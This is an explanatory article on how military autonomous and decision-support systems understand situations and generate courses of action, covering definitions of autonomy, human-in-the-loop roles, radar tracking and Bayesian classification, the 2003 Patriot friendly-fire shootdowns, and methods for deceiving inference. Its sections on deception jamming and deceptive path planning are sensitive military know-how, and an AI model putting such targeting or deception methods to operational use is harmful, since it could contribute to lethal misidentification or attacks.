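# Situation understanding and course-of-action generation in military autonomous systems

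## Autonomous systems, commander's intent and courses of action

Armed forces are building machines and software that work out what is happening around them and then propose, or choose, what to do next. Some of these systems are vehicles, such as driverless trucks and unmanned aircraft and boats. Others run on computers in a headquarters and draft plans for officers to accept or reject. The first task, situation understanding, is to work out what is present, what it means for the mission and what is likely to happen next. The second, course-of-action generation, is to produce possible ways to carry out the mission.

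A supply run shows how situation understanding and course-of-action generation fit together. Suppose an unmanned truck is carrying water and ammunition to an infantry company that has to hold a river crossing overnight. Ten kilometres short of the company, a tree lies across the road. In the perception step, the truck's cameras and laser scanner detect a solid shape where the map shows open tarmac. In the interpretation step, the software works out what the shape is and how it affects the trip. The trunk is too thick to drive over and the ditches are too deep to cross, and a clean saw cut at the base would suggest that somebody put the tree there and may be watching it. The software then generates options: take a farm track to the north, take a longer paved road to the south, wait for engineers to clear the tree, or turn back. It chooses among them by weighing time, fuel and risk. Once the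 truck acts, the view from its cameras changes and the cycle starts again.

A phone's navigation app does a simple version of this when it detects a traffic jam and offers two detours. The military case is harder because an opponent may have created the obstacle, the map may be out of date, and radio jamming may cut the truck off from anyone who could give it instructions. These same conditions make such a system worth having. The *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, lists intermittent communications, dangerous missions and the need for rapid decisions among the problems that autonomy can ease.

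### What counts as autonomous

An autonomous system chooses its own actions to pursue a goal in conditions its designers did not fully plan for, while an automated system follows fixed rules. A truck programmed to stop at every obstacle and radio for help is automated, however good its cameras. According to the defence technology news site C4ISRNET (2016), the Defense Science Board drew the same distinction, writing that an autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" based on its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation.

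Governments have not agreed on one definition of autonomous weapons systems. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, collected twelve definitions from states and international bodies. The British and American definitions differ widely, which explains a good deal of confusion.

The British definition comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine manual *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017). It describes an autonomous system as one that can understand "higher-level intent and direction", combine that understanding with what it perceives, and take appropriate action to bring about a desired state. Such a system can choose a course of action from several alternatives without depending on human oversight, although a human may still be overseeing it. Its overall activity will be predictable, but its individual actions may not be.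 British diplomats had set a stricter requirement in a 2016 paper for UN talks, which Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce. Under that requirement, a fully autonomous lethal weapon would have to appreciate "what a commander intends to do and perhaps more importantly why".

The American definition covers only weapons. It appears in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, from the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War. The White House told the department to update the directive in 2026. A weapon system counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" (that is, use force against them) without further action by its operator. The definition does not mention intent, alternatives or understanding.

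Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, meets the American definition but not the other one. It entered service in the 1980s. A sailor switches on the automatic mode and sets its limits, and the gun then picks out and shoots at whatever meets its criteria. Setting the criteria does not count as selecting the targets. Under the directive, an operator selects targets only by choosing an individual target or a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, and not a general class such as anything fast and inbound.

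The same gun, Phalanx, fails the British test. It does not represent why the ship is there or what the captain wants to achieve, and it does not compare shooting with turning the ship or launching a decoy. It applies preset rules to sensor readings, which is how the Ministry of Defence defines an automated system, and the ministry lists Phalanx as one. Norway would also exclude such guns, but for a different reason. Taddeo and Blanchard quote its position that highly automatic weapons working within tight limits of space and time are not "fully autonomous".

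Conversely, the supply truck comes close to what the British manual describes if it can understand the purpose of its trip, compare four ways round a tree and choose one unaided. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to it, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms, whether or not they are autonomous.

The British definition drew heavy criticism as a basis for weapons policy. Taddeo and Blanchard call its threshold atypically high and argue that it would let the United Kingdom field increasingly independent weapons while truthfully saying that it had no autonomous ones. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) had made a similar complaint, and a House of Lords committee asked for a definition closer to the American one. The *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) declined to adopt any official definition, mainly out of concern that campaigners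 and other states would treat one as the starting point for a ban. It also objected that the proposed wording considered what a system could do and ignored the controls around it. The UK Ministry of Defence has withdrawn the 2017 manual and replaced it with a broader one on air power.

International drafting has moved towards the American wording. The CCW GGE on LAWS is a group of governmental experts that discusses lethal autonomous weapon systems under a UN weapons convention. Its *Rolling Text* (2025) describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The description still applies if a human set the target's parameters, so a gun like Phalanx would be hard to leave out. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

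The older British definition is still the more useful of the two for understanding machine planning, because it names the abilities involved: understanding a purpose, perceiving a situation and choosing among alternatives. In 2017 the ministry thought fully autonomous weapons of this sort were unlikely to exist for many years, if ever. Language models have since brought part of the definition closer to reality, because they can draft plans to fit a written statement of purpose. Whether this amounts to understanding is debatable, but that doubt is no longer a good reason to dismiss the definition as science fiction.

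### Where the human stands

A separate set of terms describes the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person supervises and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves the action or is in a position to stop it.

All three could occur on one supply run. The dispatcher is in the loop if they have to confirm the detour, and on the loop if the truck sets off down the farm track while they watch a screen with a stop button. If jamming cuts the link, the dispatcher is out of the loop, even though the truck's software hasn't changed.

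The 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches these terms to the American categories. "In the loop" corresponds roughly to a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected. "On the loop" is closest to an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which an operator can override. The match is rough because the American categories depend on who selects the target, so a "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous even though it homes in on its target without further approval.

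How a force chooses to use a machine matters as much as what the machine can do. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to engage, which puts the operator in the loop. By contrast, the V2U, a Russian attack drone that appeared in 2025, can reportedly find, select and strike a target with no operator involved. Ukrainian intelligence describes it as autonomous.

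Autonomy is therefore different from control, and Taddeo and Blanchard fault several governments for conflating the two. France's 2016 definition, for example, requires a total absence of human supervision, with no link to the chain of command. Under that definition, a weapon that someone can recall is not autonomous, however capable it is. Taddeo and Blanchard's own definition allows a system to work without human intervention and still be under human control. However, the UK Ministry of Defence noted in its 2017 manual that an operator who moves from directly controlling an aircraft to only monitoring it will be less aware, moment to moment, of what it is doing.

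### Commander's intent and the staff's work

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. It guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits, for example because a road is blocked, and military organisations used it long before they had driverless trucks. For the supply run, the intent might be that the company must be able to hold the crossing until morning. A human driver who knows this can work out that ammunition matters more than water tonight, and that half a load before dark is better than a full load at dawn, which would be impossible to work out from the route and grid reference alone.

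A commander's intent also limits the use of force. Directive 3000.09 defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement (orders on when, where and how force may be used) and the commander's intent allow. Statements of intent are difficult for machines because officers write them for other officers, who share their training and fill in what the statements leave out. Somebody has to turn "able to hold until morning" into priorities that software can apply to a load of water and ammunition.

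A course of action (COA) is one possible way to accomplish a mission, stating who does what, when, where and why. An example is "The truck leaves the road at the culvert at 17:40, follows the farm track north and reaches the company by 18:30, so that the company has ammunition before dark." The instruction "Take the farm track" would only be a route. The extra detail in a course of action lets others coordinate with the plan and check whether it can work.

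In a headquarters, generating and choosing courses of action is the business of the staff, the officers who plan on a commander's behalf. The US Army's procedure is the military decision-making process. The Lightning Press' *Military Decision-making Process (MDMP)* quotes the Army's description of it as an iterative method for understanding the situation and mission, developing a course of action and producing a plan or order. It has seven steps, which the battalion above the infantry company would work through like this:

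1. **Receipt of mission.** An order arrives from the higher headquarters to hold the crossing. The staff gathers maps and reports and divides up the time available.
2. **Mission analysis.** The staff works out what the order requires, including what it only implies, such as keeping a supply road open. It studies the ground, the enemy, its own forces and the gaps in its information. The commander then gives an initial intent and guidance for planning.
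3. **Course-of-action development.** The staff drafts several different ways to do the job: defend from the near bank, say, or put a force across the river, or watch the crossing thinly and keep a strong reserve. It drops any that fail basic tests, such as being possible with the forces and time to hand.
4. **Course-of-action analysis.** Officers war-game each option, playing out a move, the enemy's likely reply and the answer to that reply.
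5. **Comparison.** The staff scores the surviving options against agreed criteria and recommends one.
6. **Approval.** The commander accepts the recommendation, changes it, picks another or sends the staff back to work.
7. **Orders production.** The staff writes up the decision and sends it to the units that will carry it out.

This process resembles the truck's cycle. Mission analysis corresponds to perceiving and interpreting, the middle steps to generating and weighing options, and approval to choosing. The division of labour differs, because the staff interprets the situation and proposes options while the commander decides. The US Army doctrine manual *ADP 5-0* (2012) assigns the staff to help commanders understand situations and make and implement decisions. Under the manual, planning continues after the first order goes out, and leaders revise the plan as circumstances change.

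The order of the steps also matters. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns in a handbook that when a staff does not know the process well, early errors cause more problems as planning goes on. If mission analysis places the enemy on the wrong side of a river, the staff can war-game and compare courses of action carefully and still produce a bad plan.

### On board and in the headquarters

Software can now do parts of this work in two settings. On-board autonomy runs in the vehicle and directly controls its movement or fire. A decision-support system gives people assessments or options, and they make the choice.

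Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on defence policy at the Pentagon, insist on the separation in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026). They divide a military operation into three stages: the decision to start it, the targeting process, and the use of particular weapons against particular targets. Decision-support systems belong to the second stage, where they help commanders identify targets and recommend some of them. People then decide whether to proceed and, if so, pass the targets to operators, whose weapons may or may not be autonomous. Their example of a decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which US Central Command used in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran.

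The engineering differs too. A vehicle has to respond within seconds, using whatever computer fits on board and perhaps without a radio link. Horowitz and Kahn say that these conditions call for narrow, well-bounded software, and they doubt that large language models yet add much to a weapon. A headquarters often has hours, large computers and reports from many sources, so general-purpose models are easier to use there. Mistakes also have different consequences. The truck's wrong turn puts one load in a ditch, perhaps before anybody notices. An officer has a chance to catch a wrong assessment in a headquarters, but if the officer misses it, a whole battalion may act on it.

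The line between planning software and weapon systems is sharper in law and policy than in practice. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, so on a plain reading it does not apply to planning software. But according to Just Security, it is unclear where the newest products belong. The company Scale AI has described "agentic warfare", in which AI agents propose courses of action to commanders and also "plan, test, and execute" multi-step actions. Software that drafts a strike plan and sends the orders to armed drones after one click is formally decision support, but how much of the decision it leaves to the person depends on what that person could check before clicking.

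Both settings require situation understanding and course-of-action generation, and neither is much use without the other. Whether a course of action is good depends on the situation. The farm track, for example, is a usable route only if its bridge will bear the truck's weight. A system that understands the situation well but cannot generate options leaves the truck stopped in front of the tree. A system that generates options fluently from a false picture is more dangerous, because its plans look finished. Having a human commander choose among three courses of action does not remove that danger, since all three may rest on the same error.

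## How a system works out what is happening around it

Researchers divide the process of understanding a situation into stages so that they can find where a system's errors enter. Two such divisions are Endsley's levels of situation awareness, which come from the study of human operators, and the JDL data-fusion model, which comes from military sensor engineering.

### Endsley's levels and the JDL model

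Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studies how pilots and other operators keep track of events, describes three levels of situation awareness. Perception is noticing the relevant things and their state. Comprehension is working out what they mean for one's goals. Projection is forecasting what they will do next.

Suppose a battery of air-defence missiles guards the river crossing from the supply run. Its operator perceives a contact 18 kilometres to the north, moving south at 200 metres a second. The operator then comprehends that the contact is a strike aircraft and that the bridge is its likely target, and projects that the aircraft will be overhead in 90 seconds. *Information Fusion for Situational Awareness* (Salerno, Hinman and colleagues, 2003) explains that Endsley uses "situation awareness" for a state of knowledge and "situation assessment" for the process that produces it.

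The JDL model covers the process. A group of experts under the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US military research body, devised it in the late 1980s to bring order to the new field of data fusion. Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (2023), who include some of the model's main developers, define data fusion as "the process of combining data to estimate entity states". An entity can be a single aircraft or a whole battle. The model sorts the estimates into levels:

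| JDL level | What the system estimates | Example at the river crossing | Endsley's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: signal | Patterns in raw sensor data | An echo stands out from the noise | Perception |
| 1: object | Position, speed and type of one thing | A jet is flying south at 200 metres a second | Perception |
| 2: situation | Relations among things | The jet is escorting a second aircraft | Comprehension |
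| 3: impact | Future events and their effects | The pair could bomb the bridge in 90 seconds | Projection |
| 4: system | The state of the system itself | The last radar update is eight seconds old | None |

The right-hand column follows from Salerno and colleagues' descriptions of the two schemes, but some of the matches are loose. For example, recognising a jet is perception, but judging whether it is hostile requires comprehension, because the answer depends on where the jet came from, who is flying with it and what else is happening. An air-defence computer may still make that judgement at level 1, using a rule about a single track.

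Level 4 has no counterpart among Endsley's three levels. It covers questions such as whether the sensors are aligned and whether the system's predictive models are still accurate. Steinberg and colleagues admit that it fits awkwardly with the other levels, because it differs from them in whose state the system is estimating, not in the kind of estimate. They write of the original model, "We made it up," and warn against reading the level numbers as a fixed sequence. Machine-learning software may infer a situation directly from measurements, and knowing the situation can help identify an object.

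### From echo to track

Detection is the first step. A radar compares the strength of each returning signal with a threshold and reports whatever exceeds it. Lowering the threshold detects more small drones but also produces more false alarms from birds and noise. An opponent can drown out the echo with noise jamming or use deception jamming, which intercepts the radar's signal, alters it and sends it back, as *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) describes. If the jammer delays the copy slightly, for example, the radar shows a target farther away than the real one. Deception jamming is more complex than noise jamming but takes less power.

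A single echo gives little more than a position. To estimate speed and heading, the system has to link successive echoes into a track, a step called data association. *State Estimation* (2026) notes that this step is trivial with one object and no false alarms, and hardest with many targets, the problem radar engineers first faced. The software predicts where each tracked object should appear next and draws a boundary, or gate, around that point. It ignores detections outside the gate and then has to decide which of those inside belongs to the track.

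The simplest method pairs tracks and detections so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. This works well in an uncluttered sky, but the software commits itself to one pairing even when another is almost as likely. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, sets out two ways to hedge. Multiple-hypothesis tracking keeps several possible histories alive and drops the unlikely ones as evidence comes in. Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) blends the possibilities, weighting each by its probability. For a position along one line, the blended estimate and its variance are:

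μ = Σ βⱼ μⱼ

σ² = Σ βⱼ [σⱼ² + (μⱼ − μ)²]

Here βⱼ is the probability of pairing j, and μⱼ and σⱼ are the position and uncertainty if that pairing is right. One possibility is always that the radar missed the aircraft this time. The last term increases the uncertainty when the candidate positions differ.

Suppose two detections are equally likely to be the aircraft. One would put it 100 metres left of the predicted point and the other 100 metres right, each with an uncertainty of 20 metres. The blended estimate lies midway between them, where there was no detection, but its uncertainty is √(20² + 100²), or about 102 metres. The simplest method would choose one detection and report an uncertainty of 20 metres, but it would choose the wrong one half the time.

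Blending can also fail when the software handles each track separately, because several tracks can end up following the same object, as *PKF* (2024) points out. Handling the tracks jointly helps, but JPDA still performs worse among closely packed targets because it averages over pairings of similar likelihood, according to *Co-Designing Statistical MIMO Radar and In-band Full-Duplex Multi-User MIMO Communications* (2024). The computing load also rises steeply with the number of targets, which is a problem when tracking swarms.

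*Unsupervised LiDAR-Based Multi-UAV Detection and Tracking Under Extreme Sparsity* (2026) measured the trade-off for small drones. Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) produced 64% fewer identity switches, where two tracks swap objects, than a method that commits to one pairing of detections and tracks. The average position error rose only from 0.676 to 0.686 metres. JPDA did better when drones crossed or flew close together, and the two methods did equally well when the drones stayed apart. The real-world trial involved a single drone, so the result for crossing drones still needs confirming in the field.

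An identity switch does more harm than a small position error. If an airliner and an attack drone cross paths and the system swaps their tracks, it will apply everything it has concluded about the drone to the airliner.

### Classification and the weight of a cue

Once it has a track, the system tries to identify the object. It can apply rules about speed, height and manoeuvre, or use a model trained on examples. It can also send a coded radio query, which identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. A correct answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of an answer is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because civilian aircraft may not carry the military codes and equipment breaks down.

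Bayes' rule gives the probability that a track is hostile when it shows a particular cue. Suppose that one track in 100 is hostile and the rest are civilian, and that the cue appears for 90% of hostile tracks and 5% of civilian ones. Out of 10,000 tracks, 90 of the 100 hostile ones show the cue, and so do 495 of the 9,900 civilian ones. The probability that a track with the cue is hostile is therefore 90 out of 585, or about 15%, because civilian tracks are so common that they make up most of the tracks that show the cue.

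A second cue with the same error rates raises the probability to about 77%, provided that the two are independent. Independence here means that, among civilian tracks, those with the first cue are no more likely than others to show the second, and likewise among hostile tracks. The table shows what happens when that condition fails:

| Tracks remaining | Hostile | Civilian | Probability hostile |
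|---|---|---|---|
| All tracks | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After the first cue | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| After a second, independent cue | 81 | about 25 | 77% |
| After a second cue that half of the 495 also show | 81 | about 248 | 25% |
| After a second cue that repeats the first | 90 | 495 | 15% |

In the fourth row, the cues share a cause. For instance, a power failure on an airliner could leave it silent on both radio and IFF. In the last row, the second cue is the same reading arriving by another route, such as a neighbouring unit relaying what it has just received. It adds no evidence, although the operator now sees two reports on the screen.

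Each cue multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the cue for a hostile track divided by its probability for a civilian one. The first cue multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.05, or 18. For the second cue, both probabilities must be calculated given the first. Software that multiplies by 18 again without checking whether that ratio still applies will report a 77% probability that the track is hostile when the correct figure may be 25% or 15%.

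Evidential reasoning is meant to avoid premature answers. It lets a system assign part of its belief to a set, such as "fighter or bomber", without splitting it between the members. Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026) use this approach in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* because a combat aircraft has to decide on partial data, and they argue that uncertainty is better than a wrong identification. In a case study with eight targets, they report 88% accuracy in identifying target type and 93% in predicting intent. They generated the data themselves because no public dataset existed.

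The base-rate problem remains even when a classifier is highly accurate. Suppose a classifier correctly identified 93% of hostile tracks and 93% of harmless ones. Among the 10,000 tracks above, it would flag 93 hostile aircraft and 693 harmless ones, so about seven in eight alarms would be false.

### Relations, intent and projection

Relations are harder to detect than objects. A radar can show two launchers and a fire-control radar a few hundred metres apart, but no sensor directly registers that they form one missile battery. Steinberg points out in *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* that most relations of interest to a commander have to be inferred from what the related things are and do. He lists several kinds of inference, including that two units may be cooperating if they are communicating, and that unseen launchers are probably nearby if a fire-control radar is present.

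The usual tools are probabilistic networks, in which evidence about one thing changes the belief in others. Salerno and colleagues mention a Bayesian method for working out which units belong to the same larger force. These methods fail when a link that usually holds does not. For example, two units on the same frequency may be enemies listening to each other rather than parts of the same force. The methods also carry forward mistakes from earlier steps. If the association step has merged two vehicles into one track, later reasoning about relations cannot show that they were travelling together.

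Steinberg adopts a definition of threat as the product of capability, opportunity and intent. Sensors give fair evidence of the first two. For example, they can detect a bomber within range of a bridge, which has both the capability and the opportunity to attack it. The system has to infer intent from behaviour alone.

One family of methods, goal recognition, compares what an agent has done with what it would have done under each possible goal:

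P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

The software treats a path as likely for a given goal if it is close to the most efficient way of reaching that goal. An aircraft that flies straight towards the bridge therefore raises the probability that the bridge is its target. But if a friendly airfield lies beyond the bridge on the same line, the same path also fits an aircraft going home. The software can distinguish the two goals only when the aircraft turns, dives or flies past the bridge.

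Trained models have the same problem. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) describes a neural network that sorts drones into six classes of intent. The network receives 18 measurements at each instant over a 30-second window, including speed, heading, distance to the protected site and time spent hovering. The signs that a drone is on an attack approach appear only in the last five to eight seconds of the window, when its heading steadies and it begins its final descent. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 100 to 160 metres in that time. A network can therefore classify complete recordings accurately and still give a defender little warning.

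Projection, the last step, predicts how the situation will develop. The simplest method assumes that an object will hold its present course and speed, which works over short periods but fails as soon as the object manoeuvres. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) instead uses a network to predict an enemy aircraft's intent from a sequence of its recent positions, speeds and headings, so that the defending drone can begin its own manoeuvre earlier. This design assumes that past movement reveals intent, which is not true when a pilot is feinting or has just received new orders.

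A full projection also has to include the defender's own actions. Steinberg's account of level 3 covers how one's plans affect the enemy's behaviour, and vice versa. For example, an approaching aircraft may turn away when the battery switches on its fire-control radar, and a forecast that ignored this effect would then be wrong.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based missile system whose computer tracks and classifies targets from radar data. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

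On 22 March 2003 a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The computer identified such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply. The criteria were very broad because they reflected the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The British board of inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

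The battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They had about one minute to decide, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. They could not see the wider air picture. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery.

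The missing IFF reply was weaker evidence than it appeared. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery could send encrypted queries, but it had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using in Iraq. The computer's criteria also already included the lack of a reply, so it was not separate confirmation of the symbol on the screen.

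US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, who had followed existing procedures, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that a working encrypted reply would have prevented the shot, but it also listed the classification criteria, the training, the rules of engagement and the battery's isolation as contributory factors. The British account explains more, because transponders do fail and a sound classification rule has to allow for that.

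In Endsley's terms, much of the perception was accurate, since the radar tracked a real descending object. Comprehension failed because neither the computer nor the crew connected the track with a coalition aircraft following the published speeds and heights for returning to a nearby base. Projection also failed. The board judged that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

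The second shootdown, on 2 April, involved a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre then ordered the launch.

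John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who led the Army's later study of Patriot crews, adds details that partly conflict with this account. According to his *Patriot Wars* (2017), the system had reported a false track of a ballistic missile, later traced to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no missile and locked onto the F/A-18.

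Hawley's account explains how trained operators confused a jet with a much faster missile, which Central Command's public summary did not. Under either account, the second report deserved little extra weight unless its source of error was separate from the first's. Two radars affected by the same interference, or two crews who heard the same alert, are closer to the bottom rows of the Bayes table than to the 77% row.

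False alarms were more dangerous because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine ballistic-missile engagements in 30 days among some 41,000 coalition sorties, which it rounded to 4,000 friendly aircraft for each enemy missile. At that ratio, the cue from the Bayes example would raise the probability that a track was hostile to only about 0.4%, and two such cues, if independent, would raise it to about 7.5%. Patriot had better evidence, since ballistic missiles fly very differently from aircraft. But the board calculated that the batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could kill somebody.

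The board also found that Patriot batteries, airborne radar aircraft and warships were far from being able to match their tracks with one another, and that a battery could be "very much alone". In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that the Army had already seen the misclassification problem in earlier operational tests. Software upgrades did not fully correct it, and crews did not learn about it in training. Two of the 11 engagements by American batteries in the campaign (18%) were against friendly aircraft. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic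 had "atrophied".

### Deception and unfamiliar conditions

Nobody was trying to fool the Patriot crews, but in most wars an opponent would be, and deception can target the inference as well as the sensor. *Analytic Abduction* (2026) describes three ways to deceive the inference. In mimicry, the attacker copies somebody else's habits. In obfuscation, the attacker behaves so that no explanation fits well and the defender keeps postponing a decision. In the third, the attacker supplies evidence for a wrong explanation that the defender is already inclined to believe. This is the most dangerous of the three because the defender then acts with high confidence.

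*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) describes an experiment in which an adversary watches several agents and infers from their behaviour which one matters most and which are decoys. A parameter controls how much the agents' plans favour deception over their ordinary task. With the parameter at zero, the adversary always identified the important agent. At 0.02 and above, it rated a decoy as more likely to be the important one. These results come from a model, and the parameter has no direct equivalent in the field. They do show that a small amount of deception can defeat an inference method that is accurate against agents who ignore the observer.

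*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) notes that classical goal recognition generally assumes near-optimal behaviour and treats each encounter as the only one. This makes it vulnerable to an opponent who takes a slightly longer route or returns every night. The paper therefore tests deceptive routes against an observer that learns from one encounter to the next, which is closer to a real campaign. Learning helps the defender recognise an old trick, but it also lets a patient opponent teach the defender a false pattern.

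A system can also meet unfamiliar conditions when no one is trying to deceive it. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Trained models have a similar weakness. Bhutia and colleagues report figures for eight targets in generated data, which don't show how the method would handle a ninth. The lidar tracker needs new motion settings for drones that fly differently. A deeper cause, which Salerno and colleagues identified in 2003, is that the events that matter most, such as attacks, are rare, so a learning system has few examples of them.

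Shared tests would make it easier to compare systems under such conditions. *AeroIntent* (2026) provides a benchmark for recognising a drone's mission intent using synchronised data from several types of sensor. However, a benchmark cannot test how a system performs against an opponent who has studied that benchmark and changed tactics.

### Whether correct prediction is understanding

On one view, understanding is simply reliable prediction. If a system could forecast what every aircraft would do, including how each would respond to a warning or a shot, there would be little practical reason to deny that it understood the air situation. An advantage of this view is that engineers can test a system for understanding without a dispute about what goes on inside it.

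Tests cover only some conditions, so a system can predict well in all of them by relying on a pattern that may not hold elsewhere. For example, it might classify anything that dives like a missile and does not answer identification signals as a missile. This rule is good when friendly aircraft are few and their transponders work, but not when thousands of friendly flights share the sky. The system's past scores do not reflect this change, so it needs some way to detect when its evidence or rule no longer suits the situation, an ability that JDL level 4 describes.

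Stale data is the easier problem, because software can calculate how uncertain a position becomes as the data ages. If a system has estimated an aircraft's position to within σ₀ and its velocity to within σᵥ, and the aircraft holds a steady course, the uncertainty in its position t seconds after the last detection is √(σ₀² + σᵥ²t²). With values of 50 metres and 20 metres a second, the uncertainty grows to about 200 metres after ten seconds and 1,200 metres after a minute. A turn makes it larger. The display can show this growth, for example as a widening circle. If it keeps the same sharp symbol instead, the operator cannot see how uncertain the position has become.

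Incompleteness is harder, because the system has to represent information that it does not have. Suppose the cue in the Bayes example is IFF silence, and 5% of harmless aircraft normally fail to reply. If faulty equipment and missing codes raise that to 20%, the cue multiplies the odds by 4.5 instead of 18, and the probability that a silent track is hostile falls from 15% to about 4%. The radar data are the same in both cases, and only the system's information about its own and friendly equipment has changed.

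Self-assessment also has limits, because a system may report all the uncertainty it can calculate and still be wrong. Interference can produce a false track that looks as good as a real one. An opponent can also feed the system evidence that raises its confidence, and *Analytic Abduction* accepts that no method of inference can fully defeat an adversary who has modelled the method.

A system that has to work outside the conditions of its tests needs more than correct predictions. It should also track how old its evidence is, what it could not check and whether it has left its operating envelope, the conditions engineers have specified and tested it for. It then needs a rule for acting under this uncertainty. Waiting carries risk, and an opponent who uses obfuscation wants the defender to keep waiting. The Tornado would probably have survived if the battery had briefly delayed firing, but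 a battery under attack from a real anti-radiation missile might not have survived the same delay.

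## What makes a course of action acceptable, and how that is specified

Once a system has an account of its situation, it needs a standard for judging its possible responses. US Army doctrine already sets one for the plans staff officers write, requiring every draft course of action to be feasible, acceptable, suitable, distinguishable and complete. The Marine Corps applies the same five tests, and the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* defines each in a line. Software that proposes or chooses courses of action needs these tests, and the commander's intent on which they depend, in a form a computer can check.

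### Five tests on one supply run

Suppose the unmanned truck weighs nine tonnes empty and carries two tonnes of ammunition and two tonnes of water, each on a platform that it can set down without help. At 17:40 it is standing at the fallen tree, ten kilometres short of the company, and darkness falls at 19:00. The farm track would get it there by 18:30, but the bridge on the track bears only 12 tonnes. The southern road is 60 kilometres long and would take until 19:10. The commander's intent is that the company must be able to hold the river crossing until morning. Each test rules out a different option:

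| Test | What it asks | An option that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Do the time, space and resources allow it? | The truck takes the farm track fully loaded, at 13 tonnes |
| Acceptable | Is the result worth the cost? | One of the company's three platoons drives back for the ammunition, leaving a third of the line empty at dusk |
| Suitable | Does it achieve the task and its purpose? | The truck waits for engineers and delivers everything at dawn |
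| Distinguishable | Does it differ from the other options? | A second plan repeats the first but leaves five minutes later |
| Complete | Does it cover all the tasks? | The truck leaves the water behind and delivers the ammunition, but nobody has orders to unload it or to fetch the water |

"Acceptable" here refers only to whether a plan's result justifies the resources and risk it takes. Sending the platoon would probably bring the ammunition back, but it is unacceptable because the company would risk losing the crossing in order to supply the troops defending it. The dawn delivery is acceptable because it requires few resources, and the truck could easily make it. It fails only because the company needs the ammunition during the night.

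Distinguishability is a property of a set of options, and its purpose is to give the commander a real choice. It matters less when an autonomous truck chooses its own course of action, although a backup plan offers little protection if it crosses the same weak bridge as the main plan.

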